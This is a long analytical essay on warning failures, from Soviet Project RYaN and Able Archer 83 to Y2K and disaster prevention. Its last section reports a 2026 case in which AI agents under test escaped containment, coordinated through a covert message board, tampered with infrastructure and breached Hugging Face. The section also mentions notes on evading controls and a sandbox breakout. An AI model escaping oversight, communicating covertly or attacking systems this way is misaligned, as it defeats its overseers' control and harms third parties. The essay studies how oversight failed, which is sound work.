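The senior Soviet commanders of the 1980s had seen the German invasion of 1941 as young men, and they built their doctrine around never being surprised again. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began searching the West for signs of a planned nuclear first strike. No such strike was planned, so its officers risked over-reading, or treating harmless events as evidence of an imminent attack. Some historians think over-reading nearly caused a nuclear war in November 1983, during Able Archer 83, an exercise held by NATO, the Western military alliance. Others think the exercise hardly worried Soviet leaders.

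### Project RYaN

RYaN is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack." Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB before he became Soviet leader in November 1982, told his officers in March 1981 "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy," according to a text that the National Security Archive (2018) published from Ukrainian files. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of 20 tasks. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The aim was to give the Soviet Union more time to respond, which the Archive takes to mean time to strike first.

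The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue from 1984 or 1985 in which the list had grown to 292 indicators, some of them about the White House parking lot. Others included officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums closing to move their treasures, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. A few indicators, such as activity at missile depots, could have revealed a real attack, but most were poor because the events they tracked also happen in peacetime.

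Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that stations had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it. According to an American general's summary of his account, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), Gordievsky never thought the West would attack, and his station ignored Moscow's requests until it realized they were serious. It then sent reports that he later thought might have added to the alarm. An officer risked little by reporting a full parking lot, but could expect blame if he left it out and war came. Headquarters therefore received the reports without learning that the officers who sent them had doubts.

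### Why a long list always produces signs

If each of 292 indicators has a 2 percent chance of appearing in any quiet fortnight, about six will appear on average, and the chance that none will is about 0.3 percent. Officers who look for all of them will almost always find something to report.

An analyst who sees only the positive reports will overestimate the danger of an attack. As in the earlier example, six indicators that are each twice as likely to appear before an attack as at other times raise a 1 percent chance of war to 39 percent. But the other 286 indicators on the list did not appear. Each absence is slight evidence against an attack, and counting them all lowers the chance to about 0.2 percent, below the original 1 percent. Real indicators are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but the bias would remain. Israeli analysts made the reverse mistake in 1973, when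 they explained away each indicator separately.

Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in 1984 of the danger of "getting deceived" by the indicators. He wanted constant checks on whether events really amounted to a crisis.

The KGB also built a computer model of the balance of power, with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. By 1984 the model's estimate of Soviet strength was 45 percent of American strength. The designers meant the model to show when the Soviet Union was so weak that striking first might be justified. This use would be questionable even if the figure were accurate, because an enemy's strength does not show that it intends to attack.

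### The exercise of November 1983

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Staffs exchanged messages but did not move armies. The exercise came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of maneuvers that involved 300,000 people by the Soviet defense minister's count. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

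Relations were already bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Andropov believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

A British report quoted by the National Security Archive (2025) describes changes in Able Archer 83 to the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the exercise had started with NATO's forces at General Alert, but in 1983 messages simulated each stage of the move there from normal readiness. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. During Autumn Forge, 170 flights had also brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. All of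 this would look much the same in the first days of a real war.

The Soviet air forces reacted more strongly to Able Archer 83 than to earlier exercises. On the evening of 2 November their fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. This could have meant at least 108 aircraft. The Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons," according to an American intelligence message. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November crews flew only intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

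Soviet missile forces were more restrained. General Viktor Yesin, who served with them, recalled that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert but never came close to launching. Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, denied there had been a general alert.

### How near was war?

American intelligence agencies at first saw little danger. In a joint estimate in May 1984, they said Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda.

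The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, later rejected that estimate in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which draws on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The board believed that Soviet leaders thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger." It accused the analysts of 1984 of explaining away facts that did not fit. They may have done so partly because Americans knew they had no plans to attack. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear something so preposterous.

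The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, that no policymaker in Moscow took the exercise for an attack or considered striking first. He describes RYaN as an unfinished research project. In October, a month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken." But he also confirmed that month that some stations abroad were already reporting every two weeks, so the search for signs of an attack had begun before the computer system was finished.

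Miles has better evidence about what the Soviet bloc knew. The East German military had a detailed account of the scenario beforehand and noted that the nuclear phase reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's view of the world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Gelii Batenin of the Soviet General Staff said his colleagues listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to fire.

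The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed only domestic business when it met on 15 November, although it had held an emergency meeting after the airliner incident. This evidence is less conclusive because Andropov was gravely ill and governing from his sickbed. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits.

On the other side, the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in the party newspaper *Pravda* on 19 November that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression." That could have been propaganda. A confidential General Staff journal repeated the point in February 1984. This is somewhat stronger evidence, though an officer writing there had good reason to agree with his minister.

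Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that the KGB feared Able Archer itself. He remembered a telegram from headquarters on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases that might be the start of a countdown to war. No copy has turned up, and KGB officers then serving in Washington do not remember it. Miles argues that claims of a near miss rest directly or indirectly on Gordievsky. This is fair for the telegram, but American intelligence detected the Soviet air forces' alert independently, and Gordievsky knew nothing about it.

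The alert shows that Soviet aircraft were ready, but not what their commanders believed. American analysts reasoned that a government expecting an attack would have alerted far more than a few air units. Some intelligence officials later told the board that careful leaders might have limited the alert in this way to improve their readiness without frightening the other side. The timing suggests planning more than panic, because by American dates the alert in East Germany began the night before the exercise, so nothing in the exercise could have set it off.

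Miles adds that the Soviets lifted the alert on 9 November, just as the scenario turned nuclear, which would be strange if they feared a real strike. But this argument depends on exact dates, and according to the board, most flights were suspended until the 10th.

Both sides quote Yesin, who said the missile forces knew that NATO was only holding an exercise, "although of course we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a strike. General Andrian Danilevich, another Soviet strategist, remembered frightening moments in 1983 but no sense of an immediate threat. He thought the KGB exaggerated military matters it did not understand. These men spoke years later, and officers may not want to admit panicking over an exercise. Gordievsky had reason to make his information sound important.

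The evidence suggests that Soviet commanders took precautions against an attack they thought unlikely. The two camps also disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. The National Security Archive maintains that the danger was real but acknowledges that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's main finding but doubts that it proves much about nuclear safety in general. The Soviets had watched similar exercises every year, so staying calm during this one does not show that they would have stayed calm in a worse crisis.

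Torigian also points out that some American officials believed the scare was real, and that their belief mattered whether or not it was correct. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. This belief helped persuade him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow.

### What is still secret

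The KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars. The board's report is public, but censors removed most of the signals intelligence and the descriptions of several Soviet actions, including two that probably concerned nuclear preparations. By 2015 Britain had released only the first page of its main report on the episode.

General Leonard Perroots's memorandum on the alert, an important American document, has become harder to get since the State Department published it in 2021. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the CIA could withhold the original, and the State Department then removed all 15 pages on Able Archer from its official history without announcing it.

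More documents may not settle the matter. A CIA paper on Soviet nuclear doctrine, published in 2025, says the agency did not know how far officials had used the war scare for their own ends or "to what degree it represented a real fear."

### General Perroots's decision

On the morning of 5 November 1983, Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read a report of the Soviet alert in East Germany and took it to his commander, General Billy Minter. Minter asked whether they should raise their own forces' readiness. Perroots said they should keep watching, because there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture." The Americans did not raise their readiness, and the Soviet units returned to normal within days.

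He did not know how extensive the alert was. The report on the 4th Air Army's nuclear preparations is dated 2 December, almost a month later. The halt in flying had gone largely unnoticed because it overlapped with a weekend and the Soviet holiday of 7 November. Nobody had told him that the KGB was looking for signs of a first strike. In 1989 he wrote, "If I had known then what I later found out ..."

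The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed," which is a little harsh. His advice was sound given the evidence he had. He had only one report, the exercise was an obvious explanation for it, and he would lose almost nothing by waiting for more information. But he was lucky not to know about nuclear preparations in Poland, which would have made a precautionary alert look much more reasonable. According to a CIA review of his memorandum, Perroots worried that another officer in his position might recommend such an alert, even with better intelligence.

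An American alert could have been more alarming than anything in the exercise. The Soviets had the script for Able Archer, and it did not include aircraft loading real weapons. If Miles is right that Moscow was calm, an alert might have passed without harm. But it would have removed the best reason for that calm, which was that NATO was behaving as expected.

The board thought intelligence estimates should give two figures for each possible explanation of events: how likely it was, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought Soviet fear was probably staged and still have advised acting as if it were real.

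### When the precaution may start the war

The cost-loss rule, p > C/L, assumes that a false alarm costs only C, the price of the precaution. Suppose instead that the precaution has a probability q of provoking a war that was not coming, and that this war would do harm W. A false alarm then costs C + qW on average, and the precaution is worth taking only when

p > (C + qW)/(L + qW).

The table shows how quickly the threshold rises. The conventional case uses the figures from the discussion of provocation above, where an alert is a loss of 1 unit and war is a loss of 100 without an alert and 50 with one. In the nuclear case, an alert is also a loss of 1 unit, but war is a loss of 10,000 without an alert and 9,000 with one, because preparation does little to limit the damage.

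| Chance that the alert provokes a war | Threshold, conventional war | Threshold, nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 11% | 47% |
| 100% | 51% | 90% |

If a nuclear alert carried no risk of provoking war, it would be worth ordering at a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack. Even a 1 percent risk of provoking war raises that threshold by a factor of about eighty. The last row shows a preemptive strike, which is certain to start a war. A side that strikes on a false alarm loses 9,001 units, almost as much as the 10,000 it would lose in a surprise attack. These figures count only one side's losses.

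This matters most after a surprise, when governments tend to lower their thresholds for warning to prevent another. In the earlier comparison of three warning services, the one that required the least evidence had the lowest total cost, even though it raised 266 false alarms, compared with 95 for the service that required moderate evidence. But if each needless mobilization has more than about a 2 percent chance of starting a war that costs 50 units, the moderate service has a lower total cost than the one that required the least evidence.

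A government can still let its officers report weak signs freely if it demands much stronger evidence before it acts. On 26 September 1983, five weeks before the exercise, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signaled a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, immediately judged the alarm false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment. Miles takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders did not seriously expect an attack, but it is only weak evidence. Launching missiles in reply to a false alarm would have started a nuclear war, so even an officer who greatly feared an American strike should have wanted more evidence than one alarm from a year-old system.

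## Averted threats mistaken for false alarms

In November 1983 the Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland returned to normal readiness without a NATO attack. A Soviet officer could have concluded either that the alarm had been false or that the alert had deterred NATO, and he had little evidence to tell him which. NATO had no plan to attack, so the alarm had been false. In other cases the precaution may have prevented the harm. The warning then looked false because the harm that would have confirmed it never happened. People often call this the prevention paradox.

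Epidemiologists use the term "prevention paradox" differently. Geoffrey Rose, who introduced it in 1981, meant that a measure can help a population greatly while doing little for most of the people who take part. In one of his examples, doctors had to immunize about 600 children against diphtheria to save one life. Rose's paradox would remain even if every parent knew exactly how well the vaccine worked. The paradox about warnings is a problem of evidence, because people cannot observe an attack that was averted.

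Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, advised vulnerable states such as Israel to mobilize whenever they are in doubt, even at very high cost. He also explained why this policy is hard to keep up. A warning leads the defender to mobilize, the enemy sees that it has lost the advantage of surprise and calls off the attack, and afterwards nobody can tell whether the mobilization was justified.

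This can make a warning service look much less accurate than it is. Suppose 30 percent of its alarms are real, as in the earlier example, and mobilizing persuades the enemy to cancel half of its planned attacks. Only 15 of every 100 alarms are then followed by an attack, so the service seems to have been right 15 percent of the time, half the true figure. If mobilizing always deterred the enemy, every alarm would look false.

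Luck can prevent harm too. If an enemy postpones an attack for its own reasons, the defender has had a near miss, but its precautions had nothing to do with the delay. False alarms, threats averted by precautions and threats averted by luck look the same at first, but they call for different conclusions.

| | Was the danger real? | What prevented the harm? | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
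| Averted threat | Yes | The precaution | Keep taking it |
| Near miss | Yes | Luck | The danger may return |
| False alarm | No | Nothing | Trust the source a little less |

### Did Egypt mean to attack in May 1973?

Israel's spring alert could fit any row of that table. Sadat may have called off an attack because Israel was preparing for it, postponed one for other reasons, or never intended one.

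There is fairly good evidence that an attack in May was at least an option. Marwan, who had access to Egypt's war plans, reported that Egypt had decided on it. Abdel Ghani el-Gamasy, then head of operations on the Egyptian general staff, later described a study of tides, moonlight and Israeli holidays that found suitable dates in May, around September and in October.

Sadat's accounts conflict. In his memoirs he wrote that he had no intention of going to war in May and staged the alarm to deceive Israel. But he told an interviewer that he had planned to start in May and put it off after the Soviet Union and the United States set the date of a summit. Either story could be self-serving. For example, a leader with a reputation for cunning has reason to describe an abandoned plan as a trick.

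American analysts at the time leaned toward the view that Egypt was bluffing. In the CIA's paper of 5 May, Schlesinger wrote that Egypt's moves could be preparation for war but were also part of an effort to put psychological pressure on Israel and the United States. CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), the joint estimate of 17 May, described a "campaign of threats" that Sadat hoped would make Washington press Israel. The analysts also warned that the campaign could get out of control over time. Their view of Sadat's intentions deserves limited weight, since they reasoned in much the same way in October and were wrong.

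Sadat may not have decided between war and peace. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a book chapter on his dealings with Moscow and Washington, describes his envoy Hafez Ismail impressing Kissinger with peace proposals in Washington while the war minister, Ahmed Ismail, traveled to Moscow and Damascus to arrange arms deliveries and plan the war. If Sadat was pursuing both, he could have prepared for war in May and then called it off without having bluffed.

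If Sadat did plan to attack in May, Syria's unreadiness is a good explanation for the delay. He wanted a war on two fronts, and Israel's aerial photographs show that most of the Syrian force near the Golan arrived only after the spring. But the photographs would look the same if nobody had planned an attack for May, so they do not prove that Syria's unreadiness delayed one.

Kissinger thought diplomacy had caused the delay. According to *We Will be Two Ismails*, he took credit for getting the Soviets to make Sadat wait until after Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had met the Americans in California in June. This agrees with what Sadat told his interviewer. The chapter rejects Kissinger's claim, arguing that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October. But Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, recalled in his memoirs that commanders from both countries were still choosing between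 September and October when they met in Alexandria in late August. Perhaps the leaders leaned toward October in the spring and fixed the date later.

The explanation with the weakest evidence is that Israel's preparations changed Sadat's mind. None of these Egyptian accounts says they did, though leaders seldom admit that an enemy frightened them. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Israel's alert ended in August and the attack came in October, but it is also consistent with a postponement for Syria's sake or because of the summit.

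Egypt therefore seems more likely to have postponed an attack for Syrian or diplomatic reasons than to have been deterred by Israel, and a postponement would make May 1973 a near miss. Egypt may also have been bluffing, and it has not opened the military archives that might rule this out. Israeli officials could not have worked out at the time why no attack came. They still treated the quiet as proof that Zeira was right, although only a bluff would have supported him. If Sadat had postponed the attack, the danger was still growing.

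The warning of 6 October could also have ended up looking false. According to the record of Marwan's meeting with Zamir published by Israel State Archives, Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at only 99 percent because Sadat could change his mind even with his "finger on the button." Faruqui (2018), in *Could Israel have thwarted the 1973 Arab attack on Yom Kippur?*, notes that Marwan also suggested a way to stop the attack, reportedly by publicizing the plan so that Sadat would know he had lost surprise. If Israel had done so and Sadat had called off the war, Marwan would have seemed wrong twice in six months, and Elazar would have had to explain two expensive mobilizations.

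### The year 2000 problem

Computer programmers long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many machines would read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing such code. Estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion, and the US Commerce Department put the US share at about $100 billion. When the date came, very little went wrong, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated or invented the danger.

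Engineers could show that the Year 2000 computer problem was real by setting a test machine's clock forward and watching programs fail. The repairs missed a few faults. In the last days of December 1999, about 10,000 card-payment terminals in British shops stopped working. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got mothers' ages wrong and gave 154 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Two of them ended their pregnancies as a result, and four women whom the computer had put in the low-risk group gave birth to babies with the condition.

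It is harder to estimate how much harm the repairs prevented. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less and fared about as well. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued from comparisons like this that much of the spending was unnecessary. Fewer than a third of American schools had finished repairing their most important systems by September 1999, yet schools reported few serious problems in January. Many organizations had also started their 2000 financial year in the middle of 1999, with little trouble.

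But work done elsewhere partly protected these countries and schools. They used much of the same commercial software as everyone else, so they received corrected versions that other customers had paid for. Late starters could learn from early ones that most of the chips built into elevators and machinery did not depend on the year. A school could wait for its payroll program to break and still cope well enough if the bank, the telephone company and the power station were working. Some of these countries and schools also depended less on old mainframe computers.

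Quiggin's evidence therefore counts more against the last billions spent than against the first. A bank whose ledgers would have failed had good reason to repair them, while inspecting every elevator was probably a waste. Both the repairs and the inspections were prompted by the same warning, which was right about the fault but, in many versions, wrong about how much damage it would do.

### Credit for disasters that did not happen

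The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that a leader who acts on a warning that comes to nothing visibly loses political capital or gains a reputation for crying wolf. It is less obvious whether voters reward a leader for preventing harm.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for such a reward in the United States. They compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in more than 3,000 counties at the five elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defenses and emergency planning, had no detectable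 effect on the vote.

Preparedness was nevertheless the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. The $7 estimate is rough, with a statistical margin from under $2 to about $13, and an additional project would probably prevent less damage than the average one. Despite the estimated return, the federal government spent about $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

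Healy and Malhotra list the prevention paradox as one of several possible reasons for this, since voters cannot observe what a flood would have done without the levee. They also found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Voters did not reward collective relief, such as clearing debris, even though its results were visible. People's liking for direct payments may therefore explain much of the difference.

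Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. The electoral benefit of spending more on prevention was 3.3 times that of spending more on relief. People may not vote the way they answer surveys, but the researchers also found 11 statewide referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of legislature-referred statewide referendums on all subjects.

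Both studies can be right, because the survey told respondents what each governor had spent, which real voters seldom know. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention, which would give them little reason to publicize a levee. A mobilization is different because every family with a reservist notices it, so voters know what the government spent but still can't see whether it prevented an attack.

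### Near misses that feel like successes

People often draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss even when they know luck saved them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read one version of the case, in which the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

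In a further experiment, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover. Everyone saw the same data on failures and estimates of damage to the wheels. According to the paper's supplement, Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group made riskier choices. Its members felt safer about the same probability of failure, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. A cabinet could likewise agree that the chance of war was one in ten in both May and October, yet find that chance less alarming in October.

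In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger afterwards. Sandman (2014), writing for industrial safety specialists, reports from this research that stressing how close the disaster came removes the false comfort but does not make people more careful than those who never heard of the near miss.

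Sandman also defends people who feel reassured by near misses. A safety engineer who knows that one near miss in 20 ends in an accident is right to treat each new one as a warning, but a worker who does not know the ratio can reasonably conclude, after hundreds of near misses and no accident, that none of them came very close to disaster. Israeli ministers in 1973 were more like the worker, since they did not know what share of Egyptian war plans ended in war. But they had seen only a few alarms, so they had much less reason than the worker to feel safe.

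### When "it worked" is an excuse

The prevention paradox can protect bad forecasters too. Sandman alludes to the old joke about a man who snaps his fingers to keep the elephants away and points out that there are no elephants. An adviser who keeps warning of threats that never materialize can likewise say each time that the precautions worked.

Even when mobilizing does deter attacks, this excuses a source's apparent false alarms less than such an adviser might hope. In the earlier example, a government thought its source equally likely to be good or worthless, and an alarm followed by no attack lowered the chance that it was good to 25 percent. If mobilizing makes the enemy cancel half of its planned attacks, that chance should be 28 percent, and if it makes the enemy cancel all of them, 31 percent. The difference is small because attacks are rare in that example, so most alarms followed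 by no attack would have ended the same way without mobilization.

Someone who says that a precaution averted a disaster should therefore be able to offer some evidence beyond the quiet itself.

| Evidence to look for | Egypt, May 1973 | The year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, orders or faults that existed before the precaution | Marwan's report and the planners' dates, but conflicting accounts from Sadat | Programs that failed in tests |
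| Harm in comparable places that took no precaution | No comparable case | Little harm, but those places shared other people's repairs |
| Harm where the precaution was late or incomplete | None known | Card terminals, the Sheffield hospital computer |
| Predictions written down beforehand | A date for the attack, but no known forecast of how Egypt would react to an alert | Many, some of them far too grim |

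Evidence of the enemy's intent is the most useful kind in military cases, but it does not by itself show that a precaution averted an attack. The enemy must also have noticed the precaution before changing its plans. A secret alert cannot deter an enemy, nor can one that begins after the enemy has stood down.

Comparisons work better for floods and software than for wars, because there are many counties and many computers to compare. Where there are few cases, partial failures can help. If a precaution really is holding back a danger, there should be more harm where it was applied poorly. People should be suspicious of the claim that it prevented harm if there was no trouble anywhere, even in the places that did a poor job.

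Written predictions are the easiest of these tests to carry out, and the only one that depends on the person giving the warning. Before a mobilization, an adviser can write down what he expects the enemy to do if it is deterred, if it is postponing and if it was bluffing. An army that has given up its plan can be expected to take its bridging equipment home. Egypt left much of its equipment near the canal after May, which fits a postponement better than deterrence or a bluff.

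However, a list of signs is useful only if the people who write it choose the right ones. Jewish Virtual Library reports that Israeli soldiers on the southern front had a secret document listing 14 signs of a coming Egyptian attack, and that none of them was apparent before the invasion. Handel wanted very detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, including the behavior of foreign advisers and simultaneous mobilization in more than one enemy country. Both would have distinguished October 1973 from May, when Syria had less than a third as many tanks at the front and no Soviet airlift was taking families home. But Handel published his list in 1977, when people already knew which signs had mattered.

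## Missed warnings before the 2026 Hugging Face breach

The best-documented missed warnings about AI also come from an account written afterwards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long computer tasks by itself, and no human directed the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of its staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

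### What OpenAI's staff saw

The main warning sign was that agents meant to work separately were leaving messages for one another. OpenAI says they turned a service that supplied them with software into an improvised message board. They also used it to share ways of reaching the internet. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

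The sequence below comes from OpenAI's summary, its longer technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Apparently did not tell the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
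| 5 July | The software service had failed, and responders found signs of tampering at administrator level | Rebuilt the service, closed the security holes they knew of and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Nothing, while agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked its agents to the break-in the next day |

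Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was safe. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing that its agents were the attackers.

### Why each warning failed

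The May warning failed at the communication stage because the team's information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. WIRED asked why the employees who knew about the message board had not told the security leaders, and a spokesperson said only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI has not explained what the team thought it was looking at.

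Frequent misbehavior by AI agents may have made the warnings easier to miss. Agents often cheat on tests, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already documented dozens of incidents of misbehavior across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The first message on the board, on 12 May, was only a request for a missing file. A busy researcher could have dismissed it as harmless, though agents reaching the internet without permission should have been harder to overlook.

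OpenAI may have had other internal warnings. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* quotes a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that an agent had left instructions on escaping OpenAI's controls, apparently for future versions of itself. One source said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. It is unclear how much these events overlap with the ones OpenAI has described.

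On 27 June the responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using the message board and moving through the internal network, but they let the test continue. OpenAI's technical report includes the decision but not the reasons for it, so any explanation is partly a guess.

The most natural guess is that the responders assumed the hacking was part of the test. The agents were being tested on hacking, so it may have looked like the test was working as intended, much as Egyptian troop movements in 1973 looked like an exercise. OpenAI had also checked the test environment beforehand and believed it was secure. The responders probably did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the software service the day before, since OpenAI describes this as a finding of its later investigation.

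The disruption of stopping a test may also have kept staff from acting, but there is no direct evidence for this. Pausing one test would probably have meant losing some results and a few people's time, so by the cost-loss rule even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified it. The calculation would be different if staff received dozens of similar alerts a week and had to stop a test for each one.

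The failure of 5 July resembles Pearl Harbor more than Israel in 1973, because the security team acted quickly but against the wrong danger. It treated the episode as a security hole, which it closed. Rebuilding the service also accidentally erased the message board. Two days later, the same kind of agents resumed the same kind of test, and some were on the internet again within about a day.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point." Yet the responders of 27 June had identified the message board eight days earlier. Knowledge was therefore divided among the security staff, as well as between them and the researchers. OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is plausible, since a security team would want to know how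 an intruder got in, while an alignment team (one that studies whether models do what their developers intend) would ask why the agents were cooperating.

thezvi, in *What Happened*, calls it "utterly insane" to have let the models carry on after the July outage. That judgment benefits from knowing what came next. But responders had just found signs of administrator-level tampering, and a longer pause to find out what the agents had been doing would have been reasonable even without hindsight.

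During the attack itself, OpenAI failed to collect the warning signs. It had automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI is judging them on an incident it has already studied closely, and it doesn't say how many false alarms they would raise in an ordinary week. The alert of 27 June also shows that a timely alert may not be enough.

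None of this is evidence of a cry-wolf effect. OpenAI's summary mentions no earlier false alarms, and nobody is known to have cited one as a reason to let the test run. To establish the effect, investigators would need the log of earlier alerts and a record of what the on-call staff said about them. A near-miss explanation fits the known facts slightly better, because agents had broken the rules in May without visible harm, but it is unclear whether anyone on call in June had heard about that.

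Outsiders cannot check much of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the May sighting, and examined the agents' conduct rather than the staff's decisions. OpenAI seems unsure how much blame to accept. It wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could have" in the technical report published the same day.

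### Nine months of public signals

People outside OpenAI had warnings too. Digital Spirits' August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists incidents since November 2025 that its author thinks officials mostly ignored. A warning shot is a limited incident that shows a greater danger is real before it arrives.

| Date | Incident | Who started it | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
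| November 2025 | Chinese state hackers automated 80 to 90 percent of several operations with Anthropic's Claude | Human attackers | Anthropic's own announcement, widely covered |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records | A human attacker | Lesser-known security firms |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview broke out of its test environment and posted on public web pages | The model, without instruction | A 244-page document about the model |
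| May 2026 | In a breach of a Mexican water utility, Claude picked out the physical control systems as a target | Human attackers, but the choice of target was Claude's | A report by the security firm Dragos |
| July 2026 | JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware operation that AI ran from start to finish | An unidentified attacker | A report by the security firm Sysdig |

The first of these briefly made the front pages. Congress then held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and by the new year the subject had largely dropped out of the news.

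The list looks more damning in hindsight than it would have at the time. Most of the incidents involved criminals or spies misusing AI. A company could have responded to those by tightening its checks on customers and still seen no reason to inspect its own tests. Only the Mythos escape closely resembles what happened at OpenAI, and it should have prompted other developers to look for the same problem. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI did.

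### Why this incident was noticed

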